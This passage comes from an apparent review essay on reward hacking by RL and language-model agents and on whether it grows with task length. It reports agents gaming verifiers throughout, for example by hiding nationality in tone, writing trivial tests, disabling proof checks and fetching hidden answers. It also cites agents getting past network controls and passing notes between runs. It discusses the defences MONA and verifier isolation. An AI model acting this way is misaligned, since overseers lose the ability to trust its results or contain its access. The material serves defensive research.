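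The reduction in the number of tests is greater for larger systems. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but LogiGear Magazine gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three settings. There are 120 groups of three settings with eight combinations each, or 960 combinations in total, and each test covers 120 of them.

The number of tests needed to cover every combination of three on/off values grows slowly as settings are added. A random test has a one-in-eight chance of containing any particular combination. With 10 settings there are 960 combinations, so the expected number still missing after N random tests is 960 × (7/8)^N, which falls below one at N = 52. Some set of 52 tests must then miss nothing, because the average could not be below one if every set missed at least one. With 100 settings there are 1,293,600 combinations, and the expected number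 missing falls below one at N = 106. Ten times as many settings therefore need only about twice as many tests. Careful design requires fewer tests than random selection, but in both cases the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of settings.

The number of tests needed grows much faster with t, the number of conditions that must coincide. If each parameter has ten values, covering every combination of values takes at least 100 tests for pairs of parameters, 10,000 for groups of four, and a million for groups of six. For the device with 20 inputs, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every group of four. The method therefore scales well if longer tasks only give an agent more things to do, but poorly if they lead to exploits that require a combination of more steps.

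These arrays ignore the order of events, which often matters for agents. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) extends the idea to sequences. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests are enough to include any three events in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. For 80 events, 42 tests are enough. The gridworld hack requires the agent to block the camera before it pushes a box into the hole. A tester who had listed both events would have covered that order with two tests, by running all the listed events in any order and then in reverse. But the tester would first have to think of including blocking the camera in the list. The method also assumes that each event happens exactly once, and agents often repeat actions.

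### Accidental faults and deliberate search

A serious limitation of the software results is that nothing was searching for the combinations that testers had left out. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six data sets. The faults occurred naturally in five of them, and researchers planted the faults in the sixth.

Reinforcement learning can act as such a search. If designers test every combination of three conditions and fix every exploit they find, the remaining exploits will all need at least four conditions, and training will reward an agent for any it finds. About 2% of the NASA failures, or roughly seven of the 329, needed more than three conditions. Ordinary users might rarely encounter such a fault, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts and gets more reward each time it triggers the fault may come to rely on it.

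Low numbers in accidental faults therefore don't predict which exploits agents will use once designers have removed the easy ones. They are still informative about the starting point, where simple faults are common and testers can find them systematically. An agent can't use a fault that has already been fixed.

Kuhn and colleagues themselves cautioned in 2004 that testers never know in advance how many conditions it will take to trigger the worst fault, and that the approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. The approach also requires a small set of values for each input, which testers usually get by dividing a wide range into groups and assuming that the software treats every value in a group the same way. An agent's actions are commands and programs of almost unlimited variety, so designers would have to group them too, and an exploit could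 be hidden in a group they had assumed was harmless.

NIST regards working out the correct result for each test as the most glaring problem. A successful exploit is harder to notice than a crash because it looks like a pass. BenchJack avoids this problem because its exploits do none of the intended work, so any points they receive must be undeserved. During training, however, agents mix legitimate work with shortcuts, and a high score alone doesn't show which produced it.

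## The case for limiting what agents can learn or reach instead of listing exploits

Designers who use a checklist or a covering array still have to find an exploit, or its cause, before they can block it. Some researchers try to avoid that search by limiting what the agent can learn or reach. One method changes training so that the agent gains nothing from long plans its overseers would not endorse. Another keeps the verifier and its answers out of the agent's reach.

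Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the training method, say that in particular cases designers can prevent bad behaviour that they know they won't be able to detect.

### How MONA changes training

The method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent toward the action with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

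Here r₁ is the reward for the current action, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and so on to the end of the task. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The gridworld agent learns to block the camera because of these later rewards.

MONA first drops every term except r₁. The agent then has no reason to block the camera, but it also has no reason to walk toward a box, because walking earns nothing until a box falls in. So MONA adds the overseer's approval, a₁, which is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent then maximises r₁ + a₁. The overseer can be a person, a model of people's judgments or a hand-written rule. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

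Suppose the gridworld agent is four moves from pushing in its first box, and approval equals the score that a well-behaved policy would earn from the next position. A move toward the goal loses the agent 0.01 and leaves three moves, from which the well-behaved policy would earn 0.97, so the agent gets 0.96. Blocking the camera also loses 0.01 but leaves the well-behaved policy further from finishing, so the agent gets less. The overseer only needs to know that blocking the camera doesn't help get one box into the hole, not that it's a trick.

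Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. If the overseer waited for the final score and approved whatever had led to a high one, blocking the camera would earn high approval, and approval would bring back the later rewards in another form. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. In the safest, the overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. A less restrictive option is to judge whether it would help the agent finish it. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might predict that a hack will score well without mentioning that the designers would object to it. The least restrictive option is to run the whole attempt and use its real reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

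The paper also proves a theorem about control incentives, which an agent has over anything it could score better by controlling. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has this incentive over every later state of the environment and every later reward. A MONA agent has it only over the action's immediate result and the reward and approval for that action. The proof uses the fact that an incentive over a quantity exists only if the action can influence a reward that training counts through that quantity, and MONA doesn't count later rewards.

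The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a MONA agent could end up carrying out a hack whose first step happened to look good, or keep a habit of cheating learned in earlier training.

If the method works, the number of possible action sequences matters much less, because training no longer favours a sequence for its total score. The overseer approves each step, so the number of approvals grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But each judgment may get harder on longer tasks, since the overseer has to estimate how useful an action will be hours later.

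### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on the two language-model tasks described earlier and on the gridworld. In the language-model tasks, the MONA agents and the ordinary agents received the same rewards, and the reward for the first step served as the approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward for the second.

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether each was valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems to improve much. They believe this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways.

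After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking heavily. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA agents earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers kept hidden.

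In the loan task, where each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agents, which hinted at nationality through tone, scored more. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply but the MONA agents' scores did not.

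In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality only through tone. The penalty therefore did not cause the concealment. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject.

A variant of this task shows why approval must not depend on outcomes. The researchers gave each rewritten application to a frozen model, which training did not change, and based approval on whether that model decided correctly. The agent soon learned to sway the frozen model through tone, so nationality again affected the decisions. Training still counted only one step, so short-sighted training alone did not prevent the hack.

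In the gridworld, the researchers varied the horizon, which is the number of steps of reward that training counted, from 1 to 50. The agent did not learn to hack with a horizon of one step, and it hacked more often with longer horizons. Adding random errors to the approval made the agent worse at the task, so it needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons. In a separate test, training with MONA also removed the hack from an agent that began by using it every time.

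Another version of the gridworld required one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack took, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned it. MONA therefore works best against the long, elaborate exploits that are central to the counting argument. But designers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to choose the horizon cautiously.

These results come from two tasks of two steps each and a toy world, so they don't show how MONA would perform on a software project that takes hours. The team also built an auction game in which it expected ordinary agents to collude, but the agents never settled into colluding, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

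Few follow-ups have been published. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used data released by the original team to check the neural-network results in the gridworld, but did not repeat the full training. Ordinary agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA agents never hacked it and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

Those MONA agents received near-ideal approval, computed from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. He
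 notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The learned approval also relied on a model trained to predict the known hack, so this version still required designers to identify exploits in advance.

### What MONA costs

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as copying the expected answers into the code. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. This could severely restrict agents that write and run whole programs in a single action, because the program could contain the entire exploit.

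MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand. AlphaGo's move 37 would be hard or impossible to learn this way. How much is lost depends on how good the overseer's foresight is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible policy. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

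Because of these drawbacks, and because they thought patching still worked well enough, they recommended more monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of early 2025. They made an exception for cases where designers can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that short-sighted training might keep AI systems from pursuing goals such as acquiring resources, at least to some degree. It also warns that even a system that only answers questions and aims only to predict accurately could gain from steering users toward questions with predictable answers.

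### Keeping the verifier out of reach

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to back up training with monitoring and computer security in case a model turns out to be misaligned. For reward hacking, the most relevant security measure is to separate the agent from its verifier.

Many verifiers run in the same environment the agent has just worked in, which Wang and colleagues call an isolation failure. In FrontierSWE, protecting the score file would not be enough, because the agent could also alter the software the verifier runs on.

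Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, apply a standard security principle, which is to give each part of a system only the access it needs. Their framework, SplitBench, divides grading into three stages:

1. The agent works in its own environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies out only the changed files in folders meant to hold its work.
2. SplitBench adds those files to a fresh copy of the original environment and runs the agent's code on the test inputs. This environment has no network access and doesn't contain the expected answers.
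3. A separate program, called the Oracle, compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides the score.

In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". Its code might take over the test environment and report that every test passed, but the Oracle would disregard that report and check whether the output is "ace". The code doesn't receive the test inputs until grading, so in a well-tested task it can produce the right outputs only by doing what the task requires.

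This prevents tampering with the tests, the tools the tests use or the reported results, however many steps the method takes and whether or not anyone foresaw it. Designers can concentrate on what crosses the boundary between the agent and the verifier.

They can still get that boundary wrong. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* warns that if the list of files to transfer is too broad, tampered files can be transferred along with the real work. Its method drafts the list by running a known solution and recording which files change. Zarov and colleagues apply the same principle in training by keeping reference answers on a server outside the agents' environment. They point out that isolation limits what a submission can do while it runs, but not what it contains.

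Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks. Most of the others didn't fit the design, for example because the agent had to leave a service running or meet a speed target. In 87 of the converted tasks, SplitBench still accepts the original test program's reports on whether existing features work, because converting thousands of those tests would have been impractical. An agent could forge these reports, but it would still have to pass the tests of the new feature.

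The original graders accepted 230 of 429 tampering attempts, and SplitBench accepted none. That zero is weak evidence, because the team included a converted task only after the task had rejected every attack written for it. A later trial is more informative. In it, a model completed 307 attempts to pass tasks without solving them, often with access to the grading code. It succeeded 64 times, but never through a flaw in SplitBench itself, though the researchers had told it not to try to break out of its container or attack the network controls.

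Limits on network access are less precise. SplitBench can restrict an agent to approved sites, but it can't control what the agent does there. Houlamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents got past network controls through flaws in a package server they were allowed to use. Agents had earlier used the same server to pass notes between runs.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

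Of the 64 successful attacks on SplitBench, 47 exploited weak tests that came with the original tasks. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test only checked that the correct number appeared somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote out every number below ten million. SplitBench protected the test from tampering, but the test was too weak to prevent this. Recomputing the result would not have helped, because the file did contain the right number.

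Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, found the same limit when they analysed which exploits each of six isolation measures would have prevented in 314 attempts that involved cheating. For each of four kinds of weakness, including visible answers and graders that the agent could alter, running the verifier in a separate environment removed the exploit routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. None of the six measures helped with tests that missed the designers' intent, or with graders that treated a crash or other failure as a pass.

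In one of their cases, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Its submission contained a setting that turned off part of the checking. The separate verifier rebuilt the project from scratch with that setting still in place and gave it full marks. In another case, an agent had to work out which records belonged together, but it downloaded the hidden answers from a public site and submitted groupings based on them. The verifier received only the submitted file, which was correct.

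Designers can use a general rule to fix graders that treat failures as passes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives the agent zero if its code fails to build, some tests don't run or grading takes too long. Weak tests need more specific fixes. One of the benchmark's tasks is to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua. An interpreter that ignored errors could run every ordinary test program to the end, so the verifier includes programs that must stop with an error. A designer has to think of the shortcut before deliberately adding such a check.

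## What counting action sequences does and does not show

An environment can have |A|^H action sequences but only a few causes of exploits. Whether the number of sequences or the number of causes matters depends on what designers can check and what they can take away from the agent.

### Sequences, minimal exploits and kinds

Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions at each step and gets an undeserved reward whenever it takes three different actions, A, B and C, in a row and in that order. Of the 1,000 possible three-step sequences, one contains this run.

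For longer tasks, it is easier to count the sequences that avoid the run. Write f(n) for the number of n-step sequences that do. Adding any of the ten actions to a safe sequence of n − 1 steps gives 10 × f(n − 1) sequences, but some of these have just completed the run. Each of those is a safe sequence of n − 3 steps followed by A, B and C, so there are f(n − 3) of them, and

f(n) = 10 × f(n − 1) − f(n − 3).

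With f(0) = 1, f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 100, this gives f(10) = 9,920,149,960 ten-step sequences without the exploit. The other 79,850,040 contain it.

| Steps | Possible sequences | Sequences with the exploit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 79,850,040 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | about 6.3 × 10^999 | 63% |

The share rises because a longer sequence has more places for the run to occur. The counting argument requires only that the share doesn't shrink too fast, so this example is more favourable to it than necessary. But the designers' work stays the same, because a check that tracks the agent's last two actions can block C after A and B in a sequence of any length.

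An exploit is minimal if leaving out any step would stop it from earning the reward. All 79,850,040 sequences contain the same minimal exploit plus seven other actions. Real exploits probably include unnecessary steps too. Desai and colleagues saw exploit attempts of 30 to 40 steps, but an agent may spend many of those steps reading files or trying things that fail, and the part that earns the reward may be much shorter.

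If other actions can also come between A, B and C, 701,908,264 ten-step sequences contain the exploit, almost nine times as many as before. There is still only one minimal exploit, but the check now has to keep track of how many of the three actions the agent has already taken.

None of this proves that the number of minimal exploits stays small. A longer task may allow exploits that need more steps, and there could be as many as |A|^k different minimal exploits of k steps. Counting sequences gives only this upper limit, so the number of minimal exploits might stay constant as tasks get longer or grow almost as fast as the number of sequences. Even a single minimal exploit is a problem if the designers don't know which actions to check for.

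An exploit kind is a group of exploits that share a cause. If each minimal exploit belongs to one kind, there can't be more kinds than minimal exploits, but the number of kinds depends on who does the grouping. Arguments for growth have the same difficulty. Wang and Huang argue that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools. They concede that the number of aspects of quality depends on how an analyst divides quality up, but say their results hold for any division, as long as the evaluation leaves something out.

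That reply defends their claim that agents neglect whatever nobody evaluates, but not their claim that coverage falls toward zero. The second claim requires every interacting pair of tools to add an aspect that takes resources to evaluate. An analyst who treated "passes data correctly between tools" as a single aspect and had one method for evaluating it would find no such decline.

### When designers can ban a move

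Suppose there are 20 elementary moves, such as opening a particular folder or contacting a particular server, and that any sequence of five different moves, in any order, is an exploit. If no shorter sequence works, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 minimal exploits, or 1,860,480.

If the intended task needs none of these moves, designers can ban all 20 without examining any chains. Sixteen bans would be enough, because the agent can't build a chain of five different moves from the four that remain. With 40 moves there are 78,960,960 chains, about 42 times as many, but designers need only twice as many bans to rule out every move.

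Designers can therefore manage a huge number of exploits if each one includes a move that they can remove without preventing honest work. Deleting a file of leaked answers meets this condition, but banning package installation in Xiaomi's training would not have.

If honest work needs all 20 moves, designers can't ban any of them, and the verifier has to check combinations. If order doesn't matter, the 1,860,480 five-move chains reduce to 15,504 sets, because each set can be ordered in 120 ways. If order does matter and the bad chains have nothing in common, the verifier needs a separate decision for every chain, or about 670 billion decisions for chains of ten moves.

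Bad chains usually have something in common, so one rule can cover many of them. For example, a rule against installing any release newer than the bug covers every chain that installs such a release, whatever the agent does before or after. When the combinations involve only a few actions, designers can also use covering arrays to test them with relatively few tests.

Whether to count sequences or causes thus depends largely on how often exploits need moves that honest work does not need. Longer tasks may also leave designers fewer moves to ban, regardless of how many sequences are possible, because an agent that has to build a whole product probably needs more tools and permissions than one that repairs a single function.

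### The chance that an agent finds an exploit

Suppose an agent acts at random and has a 0.1 chance of taking each step that an exploit needs. It will find a two-step exploit about once in 100 tries and a six-step exploit about once in a million. The long exploits that designers would struggle to foresee would also be very hard for such an agent to find.

A longer attempt gives an agent more chances to find an exploit, but mainly a short one. If an agent takes a thousand random steps, with ten actions to choose from at each step, a particular two-step sequence is almost certain to appear, while a particular six-step sequence appears in about one attempt in a thousand.

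But training involves many attempts. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 100,000 attempts, and a 63% chance in a million. Once the agent has received the reward, training makes the steps that led to it more likely, so the next success may come much sooner.

The low odds of completing a long exploit are even less reassuring when an agent can plan. Suppose an agent understands how its work will be scored and takes each necessary step with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. Its chance of completing a six-step exploit rises from one in a million to 53%. For a two-step exploit, the same improvement raises the chance only from 1% to 81%. Tests with a weak planner may therefore badly underestimate how often a stronger one will find long exploits.

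Prior knowledge has a similar effect because it can turn several steps into one idea. A language model that has read many discussions of software repair doesn't have to discover separately that it can install a package and that the package contains readable code. The agent may need six commands to look up the repair, but it only has to think of looking it up.

If each correct step of an exploit earns some reward, the agent can learn the steps one at a time. At about ten tries per step, it would need roughly 60 tries to learn all six steps instead of a million. A verifier that gives some credit for each passing test could lead an agent toward an exploit this way. In the gridworld hack, the agent got no partial reward, because blocking the camera lowered its reward at first.

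The chance of hacking at each step also may not be constant. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents played several games in a row and could remember the earlier ones. The researchers recorded whether an agent hacked at any point in the series, because hacking often began only after the agent had built up context. With a constant chance p at each step, the chance of at least one hack in H steps would be 1 − (1 − p)^H. If p is one in 2,000, that is 0.5% over ten steps and 39% over a thousand, even though the number of exploits is the same. If p rises as the agent learns about its surroundings, the chance over a long attempt is higher still.

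Models can also differ greatly in how often they use the exploits available to them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model that had received further training by reinforcement learning. The survey calls this evidence suggestive because it covers only one family of models. But both models were tested on the same benchmark, so the number of possible action sequences is unlikely to explain the 23-fold difference.

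### Why a count is not a probability

Some philosophers and AI researchers object more generally to inferring that something is likely because it can happen in many ways. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) make this objection to a different argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that hide their real goals. Its proponents reason that many more goals would lead a system to do this than to behave well for honest reasons.

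Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of the counting argument. A neural network was trained on 992 examples to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right is 19,999 to the power 99,999,008, and almost all of them get most of the other questions wrong. If training chose among these functions at random, the network would have failed on new questions, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

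Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These bad solutions were often close to the ones that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training evidently favours some solutions over others.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is:

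- 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random on the circle;
- 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius;
- 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Each method of drawing the line treats something different as equally likely, so "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method. The probability of an exploit likewise depends on how the action sequences are weighted. If all 10 billion ten-step sequences are equally likely, the chance of picking one that contains the run A, B, C is 0.8%. Sorting the sequences into those that contain the run and those that don't, then giving each group equal weight, makes it 50%. Neither figure estimates how likely an agent is to produce the run during training.

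Commenters replied that the parody should count settings of the network's parameters, which training adjusts, instead of functions. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have more of them, so counting settings would correctly predict that the network learns to add. Another commenter asked what counting contributes once outcomes are weighted by simplicity. One answer was that every calculation of this sort multiplies the number of outcomes by the probability of each. That seems right, but the calculation then requires knowing the probabilities.

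*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts counts as some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how training works. It suggests that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because it selects for legs.

The objection is a good reply to anyone who expects agents to cheat simply because most sequences, or very many of them, are exploits. It does not affect the claim that designers have too many sequences to review, because that claim is about their workload and assumes nothing about which sequence the agent will follow.

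The addition example also should not make designers confident that training will avoid exploits. The functions that merely fitted the 992 examples scored no better on them than the function that really adds, so the reward did not favor them. But an exploit may score higher than honest work, and training then pushes the agent toward it even if it is the only exploit in the environment.

### Counting states instead of sequences

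Reinforcement learning theorists usually attach a reward to each pair of state and action, so we could count these pairs instead of action sequences. A state is everything about the environment that affects what can happen next, such as the positions of the agent and the boxes in the gridworld. With |S| states and |A| actions, the table of rewards has |S| × |A| entries, however long the task is. On a longer task, the agent just uses the same table more times.

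In the gridworld, the agent can stand in at most 16 cells, and each of the two boxes can be in one of 16 cells or in the hole, so there are at most 16 × 17 × 17 = 4,624 states. The agent can move in four directions, so the reward table has at most 18,496 entries, whereas there are about 10^30 sequences of 50 moves.

A designer could find the mistake by going through the table, without thinking of the camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 even when the other box is already there, but the designers would subtract 1 for the second box. Correcting those entries removes the agent's reason to block the camera or use any other trick to get the second box in.

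This correction works only if the verifier can observe the state. If the verifier could detect the hole only through the camera, an agent that blocked the camera would also hide the fact the correction depends on.

The table can also be far too large to read, because each yes-or-no fact that matters doubles the number of states. A project with 30 files, each either original or altered, has 2^30 possible states, or about 1.07 billion. If the agent can alter one file per step, it can reach 4,526 states within three steps, 53 million within ten and all of them within 30. A longer task therefore exposes more of the table, very quickly at first, but after 30 steps there are no new states to reach, even though the number of sequences keeps multiplying.

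Real files can contain almost anything, so the true number of states is much larger. In the extreme case, the reward depends on the exact history of the attempt, so every sequence leads to its own state and there are as many states as sequences.

Designers have some control over this because they decide what the reward depends on. To detect A, B and C with other actions in between, a verifier has to distinguish only four situations: the agent has completed none, one, two or all three of the steps. SplitBench likewise examines only the files an agent transfers for grading.

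The number of states also affects how quickly an agent learns. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) studied how many attempts a learner needs to find a policy close to the best one. They kept the total reward for an attempt between 0 and 1 so that they could compare tasks of different lengths fairly. Two earlier researchers had conjectured that the number of attempts must grow in proportion to the horizon, which is the number of steps in an attempt. Wang, Du and colleagues proved that it need grow only with powers of the horizon's logarithm, which triples when the horizon goes from ten steps to a thousand. The number of attempts also grows with powers of the numbers of states and actions.

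Their algorithm achieves this by recording what followed each action in each state and using the records to simulate policies it hasn't tried, so it never has to work through |A|^H sequences.

Later researchers tried to remove even the logarithm. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies exactly how the number of attempts must depend on the horizon. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) notes that one such result needed a number of attempts exponential in the number of states. In this line of work, a large number of states can be a much bigger obstacle than a large number of steps.

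Designers who can search by state don't need to examine every sequence of actions. But an agent that recognises when an action has led to a new state can explore from there, so it may still find an exploit that takes many actions to reach. The theorem applies to a purpose-built algorithm in an environment with a finite set of states that the learner can tell apart. It doesn't predict how quickly a language model will learn.

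### When an imperfect reward keeps the right ranking

A stand-in reward can differ from the true reward without ever leading an agent to do worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable, for a given set of policies, if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the rooms equally. If the robot gets a point only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would rather have two clean rooms. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom, none of its eight possible plans earns more than a plan the owner likes better, even though the reward ignores the kitchen.

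That second result fails if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, it earns 0.9 points and is worth 1.9 to the owner. The robot earns more under the policy that the owner values less.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the set contains all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions at random. The only exceptions are rewards that rank every policy identically and rewards that give every policy the same score. The proof relies on writing a policy's expected return as

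J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a).

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often policy π takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less if the reward is discounted. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward increases in a fixed direction. If we can adjust a stochastic policy slightly in every available direction, and the two rewards increase in different directions, some small change will raise one reward and lower the other.

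Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or that act almost predictably, doesn't avoid the problem, because such policies can still vary slightly in every direction.

This theorem applies to short and long tasks alike, and the robot's task didn't involve an order of steps. The theorem supports the view that designers should expect an imperfect reward to be hackable, but it gives no reason to think the problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

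Results for finite sets of policies are more hopeful. Some reward always exists that differs meaningfully from the true one but never reverses its ranking of the policies, provided the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues stated this theorem without the condition, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by adding the condition. Two policies never meet it, because two points always lie on a line. If the true reward favours one of the two, any other reward that distinguishes them must either agree with that order or reverse it.

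An agent that never acts at random, and whose choices depend only on the current state, has at most |A|^|S| policies, a finite number that doesn't depend on the horizon. For such an agent, the theorem guarantees that a safe imperfect reward exists, provided the frequencies meet the added condition. It doesn't guarantee that the designers' own verifier is such a reward. Language models normally sample their words from learned probabilities, so the less hopeful theorem is more relevant to them.

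Designers may have little room to simplify a reward safely. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, where an agent has only four policies that never act at random. Only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies could be produced by any reward. For each of those 12, designers could make only two specific pairs of policies, out of six, tie without making the whole reward useless.

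The definition of hackability is also very strict, because it counts a reversal even if the agent would never encounter the policies involved. A dishwashing robot might in principle wash dishes badly while solving climate change, but Skalse and colleagues consider it very unlikely to discover such a policy. They conclude that designers must prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting how hard training optimises the reward, or else use methods that don't optimise a reward. This fits the third position, in which designers limit what agents can learn or reach.

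### How the cost of one error grows with the horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does connect errors to the horizon. It concerns an agent that trains or plans with a world model, an approximation of how the environment responds to actions. The reward is correct, but some of the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong. The model is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality.

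The paper proves that, over all stochastic policies, any imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly or either its ranking or the true one ties all policies. Unlike for rewards, there is no general guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists for a finite set of policies. The researchers therefore ask how large a reversal can be.

They let ε be the largest reversal that designers will tolerate. A reversal exceeds ε if reality favours one policy by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε. The error δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any outcome of a single action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on later rewards, so it is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. No reversal can exceed ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

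H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Suppose designers tolerate a reversal worth one step's maximum reward, so that ε = 1. If the model's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, the safe horizon is 11. Extending it about tenfold, to 101, requires a model a hundred times as accurate, with probabilities off by at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

In a simple example of this, an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until it falls into a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. One action is safe, and the other carries a 1% risk of falling. The model swaps the two actions, so an agent trained in it always takes the risky one. Its expected return in the real environment is 10 instead of 11 when the effective horizon is 11, and 50.5 instead of 101 when the effective horizon is 101.

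There are only two actions here, and the model contains one mistake. The mistake does more harm because the agent takes the same small risk more times. A longer horizon can therefore make an existing flaw worse without creating new ones, which is a different problem from the one the counting argument describes.

The growth is also much slower than that of |A|^H. A rougher version of the bound limits the reversal to about δ times the square of the effective horizon, or 100δ when γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ when γ = 0.99. These are worst cases for environments with finitely many states and actions. Beyond the safe horizon, a particular model may still cause no large reversal, and even if one is possible, an agent may not find it.

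At γ = 0, the agent counts only its immediate reward, so errors about later events can't change its ranking of policies. MONA doesn't fully benefit from this, because errors in the overseer's forecasts can still mislead the agent.

Errors in the reward itself need a separate calculation. If a verifier's reward is never off by more than η at any step, the return is off by at most η times the effective horizon. The possible error then grows in proportion to task length, which designers can manage if they score many small steps accurately. This bound doesn't help with a pass-or-fail test that accepts a fake solution, because the verifier is then wrong about the entire reward, however many steps the agent took.

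## Whether reward hacking rises with task length

The main studies comparing tasks of different lengths measured more reward hacking on the longer ones. But the longer tasks in these studies also tend to be harder, have tests that cover less of the work, or include steps the agent can't check. Any of these could increase reward hacking even if longer tasks offered no more exploits.

### Chains of one to seven tasks

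Thaman measured length most directly, by linking tasks into chains. The benchmark has four task families: preparing data and training a small model on it, investigating service logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Each has six steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones. In a three-step log chain, for example, the agent finds an unusual period in a log, extracts the identifiers of certain requests from that period, and matches them to records in other files.

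Each of the 13 models attempted five chains of each length from one to seven tasks. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

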